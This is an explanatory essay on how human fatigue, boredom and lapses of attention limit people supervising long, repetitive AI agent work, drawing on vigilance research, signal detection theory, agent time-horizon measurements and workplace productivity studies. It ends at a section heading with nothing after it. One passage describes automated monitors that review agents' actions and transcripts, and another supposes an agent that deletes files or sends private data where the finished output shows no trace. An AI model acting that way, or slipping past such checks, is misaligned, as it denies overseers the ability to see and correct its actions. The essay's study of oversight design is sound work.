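# Human fatigue and the supervision of long, tedious tasks done with AI

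## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Supervision is any human checking of that work, whether by approving steps, watching the agent, reviewing results or auditing samples. Much of the work people most want to hand to an agent is long and tedious, and so is checking it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how attention fails during long periods of monitoring, beginning with radar operators who missed faint signals late in a shift. People who supervise agents in ordinary office work now face the same problem.

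Suppose an accounts clerk has a backlog of 250 supplier invoices. For each one, she opens the file, reads the amount, finds the matching purchase order and posts the entry. This takes her about five minutes by hand, so the backlog would take about 21 hours. She gives it to an agent, which follows the same four steps for each invoice. It completes all 1,000 steps in five hours, or 18 seconds a step, and her manager asks her to supervise. Ten of the steps, on ten different invoices, will be wrong. In one of these steps, the agent picks a supplier whose name differs from the right one by a single letter, and on the screen that step looks much like the 990 correct ones.

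### What the person is there to do

The manager's instruction leaves open what the clerk should do for those five hours. She could keep doing the work herself and use the agent only to look things up, so she would have to read every invoice to post it. She could approve each step. The agent would then show her an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one step, before it acts. She could veto any step, but she would have 1,000 prompts to answer. Or she could let the agent act freely and watch it, with a stop button within reach. Nothing would force her to look, and she would have 18 seconds to notice a bad entry if she wanted to stop it before the agent moved on.

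She could also do something else and review the result when the agent has finished. This lets her set her own pace, but a wrong payment may already have left the bank. The lightest duty is to audit a sample and handle exceptions, meaning the cases that the agent or a checking program passes to her because something does not match. Sampling takes little effort, but it can miss every error. If she draws 25 of the 250 invoices at random, there is about a one in three chance that her sample contains none of the ten bad ones.

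People often call any of these arrangements a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several traditions that give the human different roles. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning the person's responses become training data. The paper also points out that the user of an agent usually has two conflicting jobs. The clerk wants the invoices finished but is also supposed to delay them to check the agent's work. This conflict contributes to approval fatigue, in which users gradually start approving prompts without reading them.

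The same paper, a position paper that reports no experiment of its own, argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, so someone has to assess the work while it runs. This seems too strong for the invoices, where a wrong supplier is still visible in the finished ledger. It is more convincing for an agent that deletes a file along the way or sends private data somewhere, because the finished product may show no trace of either.

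### Fatigue, boredom and sleepiness

A clerk who says she is tired may be mentally fatigued, bored or sleepy. Mental fatigue is a decline in performance, or in willingness to exert effort, caused by prolonged mental work. It builds up during the work and eases with rest. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something to engage with and not finding it in the task at hand. It can start ten minutes into the morning, even after a good night's sleep, and a more interesting task can end it almost at once. Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep. It depends on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day, and only sleep gives lasting relief.

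These states often occur together, but not always. An editor who has spent ten hours on an absorbing manuscript is probably fatigued but may never have been bored. A clerk who starts work on invoices at four in the morning may be sleepy before she opens the first file. The difference affects what an employer should do, because a shorter watch helps with fatigue but does little for someone who was bored from the start and nothing for someone who slept four hours. It also affects how researchers should interpret experiments. A vigilance decrement, which is a fall in detection or a slowing of responses as a watch goes on, does not by itself show which of these states produced it.

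### Hits, false alarms and two ways to miss

Judging how well the clerk supervises requires three numbers. Her hit rate is the share of real errors that she catches. Her false alarm rate is the share of correct steps that she flags as errors. Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain an error, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

A hit rate on its own is easy to fake. A clerk who objected to every step would catch all ten errors and be useless. Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, a model of how an observer picks out a signal from noise. Imagine that every step leaves the clerk with an impression of how wrong it looks, on a single scale. Correct steps mostly land low on the scale and errors mostly land high, with some overlap, and the usual version of the model gives both groups a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of the same width. The distance between the two averages,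 in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′. The point on the scale above which she objects is her criterion. Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A clerk who catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct steps has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5.

Her detection can fall for two reasons. Her sensitivity may drop, so that errors look less distinct from correct steps than they did in the morning. Or her criterion may become stricter, so that she can tell them apart as well as before but needs more evidence before she objects. The figures below are invented and follow from the model.

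| State of the supervisor | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Total objections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 50 | 58 | 2.5 |
| Lower sensitivity | 5 | 50 | 55 | 1.6 |
| Stricter criterion | 5 | 6 | 11 | 2.5 |

In both of the lower rows she misses five errors instead of two, so the rows can be told apart only by their false alarms, not by the hit rate. The two rows also suggest different remedies. If her criterion has moved, it may be enough to remind her that a lost payment costs far more than a wasted query. If her sensitivity has dropped, urging her to try harder will mostly produce more false alarms, and she needs a break, or a screen that puts the two supplier names side by side. A manager who judges her diligence by how often she objects will notice the stricter criterion, since objections fall from 58 to 11, but not the loss of sensitivity, which reduces them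 only to 55.

A low prevalence of errors makes a supervisor's objections less reliable, even when she is alert. The alert clerk is mistaken in 50 of her 58 objections because there are so many correct steps she can wrongly flag. If she supervised a worse agent, with 100 errors in 1,000 steps, she would catch 80 and raise 45 false alarms, so most of her objections would be right. A better agent therefore makes its supervisor look worse. She is as good at spotting errors as before, but a larger share of her interruptions waste everyone's time, and people are likely to complain to her about it.

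### Longer tasks, more agents

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, because the set had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

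METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), relaying an account in The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, though they fit the earlier trend.

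These hours measure how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long an agent runs. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes METR as finding that one model "could work for" at least 16 hours, which readers will naturally take to mean running time. Actual running times can be far shorter. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* put the longest-running sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at just over 45 minutes before the agent stopped, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Both measures matter to a supervisor, because running time determines how long she must watch and human time roughly indicates how much work the agent does while she watches.

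The horizon is also less informative about tedious work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The invoice backlog is therefore a five-minute task done 250 times, and today's agents passed the five-minute horizon long ago. But that horizon is set at a 50% chance of success, which is far too low for invoices. The clerk needs to know whether the agent gets 96% of them right or 99.9%, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Human time is also a poor guide to how difficult short tasks are for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An employer therefore has to measure the error rate of a repetitive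 job on that job.

AI agents also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, which is itself a supervision task, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats such data as proof that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. If anything, the lower figures strengthen the case for checking the agents' work, because, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes, work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take substantial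 human correction.

The biggest change for the supervisor, though, is probably the number of agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says that by mid-October more than two thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only watching them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

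Anthropic is further along. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Staff still direct and supervise agents on their own projects, but nobody could read everything the 30,000 do, so the company relies on automated checks, which are programs or AI models that review an agent's steps. One check reviews every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one in 47,000. Another reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human. In that company-wide system, people keep only the last of the clerk's possible duties, and software chooses which exceptions they see.

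Whether a person should supervise a long, tedious task therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether she can catch the errors, given her hit rate after some hours of a job in which almost nothing goes wrong. The second is how much of her time supervision takes, how long the agent waits for her, and how many false alarms somebody has to investigate. The third is what the firm would do instead. The clerk who posts 250 invoices by hand will also misread a name on the third day. An unwatched agent with a good automated check might do better than she does, or it might send the money to the wrong supplier without anyone noticing.

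## Why attention and effort decline during a long task

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked a version of the question about how many of the ten bad steps the clerk would still catch in her fourth hour. British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for the small blips that marked German submarines. They were trained and had every reason to try hard, yet the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

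### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a pointer that moved around a blank white face in small steps, about one a second. At irregular intervals the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. There were about 12 double jumps in each half hour, or one in every 150 steps, so they were slightly rarer than the clerk's errors. The full watch lasted two hours.

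*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on tank crews and similar teams, reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly until the end. It also reports that in many later tasks the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. If the clerk's detection followed this pattern, most of the decline would be over by the time the agent had posted 25 of the 250 invoices.

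Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. A half-hour break reduced or removed it, and so did telling observers how well they were doing. A telephone call during the watch also helped, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, lists these results, which are still difficult to reconcile with some later theories.

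The smooth decline in attention shown in textbooks is an average over many people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individual observers rarely follow this curve. Some fade early, some fluctuate, and some hardly change. The curve is therefore a poor guide to when a particular clerk will stop noticing things.

### What makes the decline steeper

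The pace of the task is probably the most powerful influence. In most of these experiments, the signals are mixed with many neutral events, such as the clock's single jumps. The event rate is the number of events per minute. When it is high, people miss more signals, and their detection usually declines more steeply over time. This effect remains when experimenters add signals to keep their share of events constant, so the rarity of signals does not fully explain it. Irregular timing also worsens detection, because observers can no longer rest between events.

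Faint or brief signals are also harder to keep detecting. In an experiment with pulses of sound, Corcoran and colleagues turned up the volume halfway through the session, and detection improved for the rest of it.

The effect of memory is more disputed. Researchers distinguish simultaneous tasks, in which the observer can see everything she needs, from successive tasks, in which she has to compare what she sees with a standard she remembers. The clerk has a simultaneous task if the screen shows both supplier names, and a successive one if it shows only the name the agent picked.

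In 1979 Parasuraman tested simultaneous and successive tasks by having people listen to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. In the simultaneous task, listeners had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise. In the successive task, they had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the successive task at 30 sounds a minute. In earlier studies too, sensitivity seemed to fall only in successive tasks with events about every 2.5 seconds or faster.

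That rule was too simple. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including slow tasks and simultaneous ones. Pace still mattered a great deal for some types of task. For successive judgements about physical features such as loudness or brightness, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose from an effect size near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest.

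More recent work also casts doubt on the role of memory. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018), 57 students watched pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes. Some had to remember the target, while others could compare the two letters on the screen. The researchers adjusted the display time so that both versions of the task were equally hard for each person at the start. Students who had to remember the target did not decline any faster, but they answered more slowly, so they looked less accurate when the researchers counted every answer after 1.5 seconds as a miss. The abstract describes this as a difference in the size of the decline, but the tests in the paper show that the memory group's accuracy was lower throughout and did not fall at a different rate. Some of the older evidence on memory may therefore come from deadlines that penalised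 slow answers.

One agent gives the clerk a step every 18 seconds, which is slow by laboratory standards. Based on Parasuraman's findings, at that rate she would mostly need to be surer before flagging an error, but she would still be able to tell a wrong name from a right one. With eight such agents, she would face a step every 2.25 seconds, which is within the range where he found that this ability declined. She also could not read most of the steps at that speed.

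### Lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion or a lapse

Researchers have disagreed about what changes in the observer since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that only the criterion moved, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock, found a drop in d′. Reviews in the 1970s mostly sided with Broadbent and Gregory. See and colleagues then shifted opinion toward a drop in d′, but over the last ten years it has moved partly back toward a change in criterion.

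A stricter criterion may be a reasonable response to the task. Observers tend to begin a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are, until they report about as often as signals occur. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, an observer who learns that signals are rare is right to ask for more evidence before she reports one. In the clerk's task, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, so a criterion based only on how often errors occur will be too strict.

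Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) identified a statistical weakness in the evidence for lost sensitivity. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. Suppose an observer catches 90% of signals early in the watch and 78% later, and never wrongly flags any of the 300 neutral events in either period. The sensitivity measure, d′, cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so the analyst substitutes half a false alarm for each period. Her d′ then falls from about 4.2 to 3.7. She may only have become stricter about reporting signals, but because her false alarms were already at zero and could not fall, the whole change is counted as lost sensitivity.

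To show that this happens in practice, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw occasional lures (words for creatures without four legs), which did cause false alarms. When they compared only the targets and the lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity vanished, but the stricter criterion remained. Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked much of the older literature. Klein and Feltmate agree with this criticism, and think it goes too far to reject lost sensitivity in every kind of vigilance task.

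Another possibility, which Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963, is that the observer isn't looking. She may have glanced away, dozed off or started planning dinner. During the lapse, she neither notices nor flags anything.

Lapses of attention are easy to mistake for lower sensitivity (d′) and a stricter criterion. The alert clerk described earlier caught 8 of the 10 errors and raised 50 false alarms. If her attention is elsewhere for three of every eight steps, she will catch about 5 errors and raise about 31 false alarms. Her measured d′ falls from 2.5 to 1.9 and her criterion appears stricter, even though neither has changed during the steps when she is paying attention.

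In 2021 McCarley and Yamani found a way to separate the effects of a stricter criterion for saying "yes", lost sensitivity and lapses of attention. They varied the strength of the signals and plotted the share of "yes" answers against it, which gives a rising curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lost sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because someone who is not looking misses even the strongest signals. Their first study found all three changes. Hemmerich and colleagues summarise later studies with the same method, which found firm evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. By 2026 McCarley, Yamani and others had published a paper whose title reports changes in bias, lapse rate and guess rate, "but not sensitivity".

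The evidence now leans towards lapses and caution as the explanation, at least for the short computer tasks that most laboratories use. This matters for the design of supervision because putting the two supplier names side by side does little for someone whose attention has lapsed. She will miss a payment of £90,000 as easily as a misspelt supplier.

### Four explanations

None of this explains why people become stricter or stop looking. The oldest surviving explanation is that attention uses a limited supply of mental resources. Watching for rare signals uses these resources faster than the watcher can replace them, so performance drops. People do report that these dull tasks are hard work. As the theory predicts, several experiments have found a steeper decline on more demanding tasks. Lack of sleep, which should reduce the supply, also makes the decline worse. But Sharpe and Tyndall (2025),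 in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, note that the theory has trouble explaining how soon the decline begins and how quickly a short break reverses it. For example, it is hard to see how Mackworth's telephone call could have restored the watcher's mental resources.

Others blame having too little to do. Monotony leads people to work automatically, they argue, and attention drifts to their own thoughts. Making the task more demanding or more varied should then help, whereas the resource theory implies the opposite. There is good evidence for this view too. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Both views may be partly right if too much and too little load are both harmful and a moderate load is best. One recent study found that pattern, but Hemmerich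 and colleagues report that it does not always replicate.

People's minds wander more as a task goes on. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute online task. Digits appeared one at a time, and the students had to press a key for every digit except 3. From time to time, they also reported how much of their attention was on the task. Between the first third of the task and the last, accuracy fell by about 7% and reported mind wandering rose by about 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two trends. This does not show which causes which, since students who notice they are doing badly may also give up and think about something else.

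Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a third account, resource-control theory, in 2015. They assume that the total amount of attention stays the same throughout the watch, and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping attention on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts towards a goal. As this control weakens, attention moves from the task to private thoughts. If the theory is right, performance on tests of executive control should decline along with detection, and any attention lost from the task should go to mind wandering. Few studies have tested this directly. One found a small correlation between the decline in detection and a decline in control, and another found no decline in control.

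The eye movements that Gartenberg and colleagues recorded fit this account fairly well. As the session went on, students took longer to look at each letter and were more likely to skip one. But the theory doesn't explain why control weakens. Gartenberg and colleagues think control itself runs down with use, which is a narrower version of the old resource theory. Hemmerich and colleagues instead suggest that people settle into a less effortful way of working because a signal is so unlikely.

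The opportunity-cost model gives a reason why people withdraw effort from a long task. Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and Myers argued in 2013 that the mind constantly weighs what it gains from the current task against what it could gain from the next best use of the same capacities, mostly without the person being aware of it. In this model, people feel the opportunity cost as effort, and they withdraw because the task has become less worthwhile than daydreaming, planning or checking a phone, not because a resource has run out. If so, performance should depend on the alternatives as well as on the task, and should recover when the reward goes up. Rann and Almor (2025) point out in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* that when someone has two tasks, performance on one may even improve while performance on the other gets worse. Their experiments combined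 target detection with a driving task, and the results did not favour any single account.

The evidence on motivation gives the model some support but is not decisive. Rewards during a watch improve performance, but only briefly. In the study by Schwartzman and colleagues, students who said they were motivated had a smaller increase in mind wandering and steadier response times, but their accuracy did not decline significantly less than that of other students.

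Two changes to the clerk's afternoon would help to distinguish the theories. Her manager could offer her £50 for every error she catches after the third hour. The offer should help at once if she has been weighing whether the effort is worthwhile, but do little if her mental resources have run out. He could also make her type in each amount before she approves it, which should make her performance worse if she is overloaded and better if she is bored. The theory that her control weakens is harder to test this way, because a reward might or might not strengthen control for a while.

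Few researchers still expect a single theory to explain the decline. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial introducing a collection of new papers, concludes that no framework so far accounts for all the findings and that several causes probably work together. That seems right, although a mixture of five causes can fit almost any result.

### Effort over a working day

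Social psychologists also studied the idea of a limited supply for many years, under the name ego depletion. Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that every act of self-control draws on the same store. Someone who has just resisted a plate of chocolates should therefore give up sooner on a difficult puzzle. Many small studies seemed to confirm this, but large joint replications did not. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues tested the idea again in 2021 with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, and their main estimate was 0.06.

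These replications tested whether a few minutes of self-control make people worse at a different task straight afterwards. Their results make it much harder to believe in a general store of willpower that any small effort can drain. They do not contradict Mackworth's finding that observers got worse at the task they were already doing.

In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) had two groups do computer tasks for more than six hours. One group did a hard version, with frequent rule changes and a heavy memory load, and the other did an easy version. Between blocks, participants made choices about money and effort. By the end of the day, the group with the hard version had shifted towards rewards that came sooner or took less effort. Brain scans also showed that this group had more glutamate,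 a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in cognitive control. The researchers suggest that glutamate builds up during hard mental work and that the brain makes further control harder to limit this build-up.

The idea is promising, but it rests on a small study in which glutamate and choices changed together. The experiment did not alter glutamate to see whether behaviour followed. It also measured what people chose after hours of work, whereas Mackworth's observers were already missing signals within 30 minutes, which a slow build-up is unlikely to explain. The result is more relevant to the clerk at four in the afternoon, when she may still be able to check an invoice properly but prefer to click "approve".

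Another biological proposal is that the brain keeps a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, and draws on it only when the task seems worth it. This would explain why a tired person can do better when offered a reward, and why low blood sugar does not always impair attention. Hemmerich and colleagues think much more evidence is needed before anyone can say that glucose or glycogen causes the decline.

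### Does the laboratory create the decline?

Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, the experiments cause the decline, rather than a natural loss of the ability to watch for things. Experimenters have people watch a dull display that they did not choose, at a pace they cannot control and for a purpose they do not share, and then measure how their attention fades.

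Some findings support the view that attention declines in laboratory vigilance tasks because the tasks are boring and imposed on people. People do better when they control the pace themselves. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study of mammogram reading, where a missed cancer could be fatal, in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall over time. But they also cite studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring that found declines much like those in the laboratory. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, which caffeine reduces, so a student's resentment of a boring experiment is unlikely to be the only cause, though the spiders' task was also imposed on them.

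Supervising an agent step by step reproduces most of the conditions that Hancock blames for the decline. The clerk's manager has told her to watch, the agent sets the pace, and she would rather be doing something else. Hancock's argument suggests that a different arrangement might avoid much of the decline, such as having her review finished invoices at her own pace.

Practice can also prevent the decline, for reasons that have little to do with motivation. In a 1981 study, Fisk and Schneider had people practise recognising the same targets over several hundred trials, until recognition became fast and almost effortless. Their detection then stayed stable through the watch, and declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate attention.

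### Can people train it away?

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that no human can sustain perfect vigilance, because attention rises and falls several times a second and the brain periodically needs to disengage from outside tasks. They accept that elite soldiers and experienced meditators can keep watch longer than most people. But close measurement often finds lapses in these groups too, so Sharpe and Tyndall conclude that such people manage the limit better but do not remove it.

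However, the clerk does not need to be perfect, and an argument that she will sometimes lapse does not rule out that practice could halve the number of lapses. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026), a later and more careful paper from the same side, treats the existence of a hard limit as an open empirical question and accepts that the results from meditators can be interpreted in other ways. It also reports that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil can reduce the decline substantially but not eliminate it. It advises against relying on long periods of passive monitoring, because no training has yet made them dependable.

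That advice is sound even if the theory behind it is wrong. Practice helped most clearly in Fisk and Schneider's experiment, where the targets stayed the same over hundreds of repetitions. The clerk will see only ten errors in five hours, and they may have little in common. One is a supplier's name with a wrong letter, and another might be a payment entered twice. A new version of the agent may make neither of these mistakes but start making a different one.

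## What long hours and repetition do to output and errors at work

Most laboratory studies of attention last an hour or two and count key presses. Employers want to know how people perform over a ten-hour day or a sixty-hour week of paid work, and economists have tried to find out from payroll and transaction records. These records cover far more hours than any experiment, but working hours rarely vary at random, so each study has to rule out other reasons why long days and poor work might go together.

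### Hours and output in a munitions factory

During the First World War, Britain suspended its limits on working hours in factories that made war material, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee sent investigators to measure how much the workers produced. Pencavel (2014) reanalysed their records in *The Productivity of Working Hours*. His main data are 122 weekly averages for four groups in one large factory, about 210 people who did jobs such as turning fuse bodies and milling screw threads. The groups' average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week.

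Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and the fitted curve peaks at about 63 hours. Output at 70 hours differed little from output at 56, so the last 14 hours added almost nothing. Average output per hour over the 70-hour week was still about 80% of the 56-hour figure, so a manager who looked only at that average would have missed how little the last 14 hours added.

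The downturn after 63 hours is less certain than the flattening before it, because few weeks were that long. Pencavel prefers the more cautious conclusion that output hardly responds to hours above 60. Output was also about 10% lower in weeks that included Sunday work than in weeks with the same total hours and Sunday off. He estimates that people who worked 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than people who worked 70 hours over seven.

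The 49-hour threshold is not universal. Among 43 women who cut shell forgings to length in two other workshops, mostly for less than 49 hours a week, output stayed proportional to hours across the full range of hours they worked. The records may also understate the harm from long weeks, since they omit anyone those weeks had made too ill to work.

Pencavel also had 77 hourly readings from shifts with ten and a half hours of actual work. Output per hour rose for the first four and a half to six hours, depending on the curve he fitted, and then fell. Hourly output cannot fall below zero, so an extra hour can reduce the total only if it spoils work already done or makes later hours worse. In *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel examined the second possibility, that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next.

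### Calls and loan applications

Call-centre work is closer to posting invoices than handling heavy shells is. In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) followed a Dutch call centre for about 16 months, using 33,123 daily records for 332 people who answered telephones. Planning software set the schedules from forecasts of customer demand, so the same person worked longer on some days than on others for reasons that had little to do with how that person felt.

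When an agent's hours rose by 1%, the number of calls she handled rose by about 0.9%. If that relationship held across the whole day, doubling a shift from four hours to eight would yield about 1.87 times as many calls (2^0.9), and each call would take about 7% longer, which is a mild decline. The formula also implies that each extra hour yields 90% of the average hourly output, however long the day is, so it could not show a sharp drop in the last hour. Collewet and Sauermann looked for a point where the decline became steeper and found none, but their agents averaged only 4.6 hours a day on calls, and almost none exceeded eight.

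The slower calls may also have been better. On longer days, customers were slightly less likely to call back within a week, and agents completed more cases without having to call the customer again.

The estimate has a weakness, though, because Collewet and Sauermann calculated working time by multiplying the number of calls by their average length. When calls happen to be long, the recorded hours rise too, which makes long days look slow even if nobody is tired. The centre was busy and agents had little idle time, which limits the problem. Still, the effect shrank when Collewet and Sauermann counted the time agents were available for calls, and disappeared when they counted all the time at the workplace, including breaks. They think including breaks hides fatigue because people recover during them. The measurement problem and recovery during breaks could each explain part of the difference.

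At a Japanese bank, people doing repetitive work became faster during the day. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) analysed 598,393 home-loan processing steps completed by 111 workers over two and a half years. Most steps were data entry, and the average one took under three minutes. Software assigned each step, so managers were not giving the more varied work to their best staff.

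Within a day, workers were faster when they stuck to one kind of step. In the fitted model, a worker who did the same step all day completed the hundredth one 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% for someone who divided the day among four kinds. Switching slowed people down, especially on the first step after a change. Over 10,000 steps, or roughly a hundred days, the result reversed, and a worker with varied experience was about 23% faster. The size of this effect is uncertain because it is a model estimate, not a comparison of two groups of workers. Its direction suggests that managers should rotate people among tedious tasks between days more than within them.

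Staats and Gino also found that workers got faster with experience up to a point and then slowed down. They suggest that boredom eventually outweighs skill, which is plausible, but they did not measure boredom. The bank's data also cannot show whether tired workers made more mistakes, because quality was high and hardly varied.

### Endurance as a skill

In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can learn to keep up mental effort for longer. They randomly assigned 1,636 pupils in six Indian primary schools to either an ordinary study period or sessions of sustained practice, usually 20 minutes long. Some practised maths problems on a tablet, while others played demanding games without words or numbers, such as mazes. The practice totalled 10 to 20 hours over about half a year.

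The pupils then took 12- to 30-minute tests of listening, abstract reasoning and maths, with the questions in random order. In the control group, the chance of a correct answer fell by 12% from the beginning of a test to the end. Practice reduced the decline in the second half by about 22%, and the games worked as well as the maths. Practice made little difference to the first questions, as one would expect if it improved endurance rather than general ability. School grades rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, even in Hindi and English, which neither group had practised. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers retested the pupils three to five months later.

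Brown and colleagues also offered some pupils toys for high scores. The prizes raised performance at the start of the test by 16 percentage points but did not reduce its decline during the test. This is evidence against the idea that people's performance declines only because they lack an incentive to continue. It is also encouraging for the clerk in the invoice example, if adults respond to practice as children do. Nobody has shown that they do, and a gain over half an hour may not hold over an afternoon.

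Brown and colleagues did have figures for adults in a job close to the clerk's, full-time data entry. These workers earned a piece rate only for fields they entered correctly, so every mistake cost them money. Their error rate still rose by roughly 12% in relative terms between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., so a worker who made one error per hundred fields at 10 a.m. would make about 1.12 at 4 p.m. Accuracy fell twice as much among workers who had not finished high school as among the others.

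### The last hour of a long shift

When speed falls and errors rise, an hour's work can have a negative value even though it still produces output. Suppose the clerk posts invoices by hand for ten hours. Each invoice she posts saves the firm the £5 an outside bookkeeper would charge, and each error costs an average of £100 to find and correct. Before subtracting her pay, an invoice is therefore worth £5 minus £100 times the error rate, which reaches zero when 5% of invoices contain an error. The figures below are invented.

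| Hour | Invoices posted | Error rate | Value of the hour | Average invoices per hour so far | Average value per hour so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 1–5 | 12 | 1% | £48 | 12.0 | £48 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.5% | £42 | 12.0 | £47 |
| 7 | 11 | 2% | £33 | 11.9 | £45 |
| 8 | 10 | 3% | £20 | 11.6 | £42 |
| 9 | 9 | 4% | £9 | 11.3 | £38 |
| 10 | 8 | 6% | −£8 | 11.0 | £34 |

In the tenth hour, she posts eight invoices worth £40 in total and makes errors that cost £48 on average. The firm would have been better off if she had gone home after the ninth hour. If it pays her £15 an hour, the eighth hour was the last in which her work covered her pay.

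Her daily average still looks good. It falls from 12 invoices an hour to 11, because the tenth hour moves the average by only a tenth of the gap between that hour and the nine before it. Even after accounting for errors, the average value is still £34. To see the loss, her manager would have to record each error under the hour in which she made it, but many errors will be discovered weeks later, when a supplier complains.

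This example depends on a steep rise in errors. If the clerk's error rate rose only from 1% to 1.12%, as the data-entry workers' did, her tenth hour would still be worth £31. Errors would have to cost about £450 each for that hour to lose money, and at that cost her first hour would bring in only about £6. When errors rise this slowly, working the last hour is a mistake only if the job was barely worth doing at all, or if the long day makes the next day's work worse.

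### Inspectors, nurses and umpires

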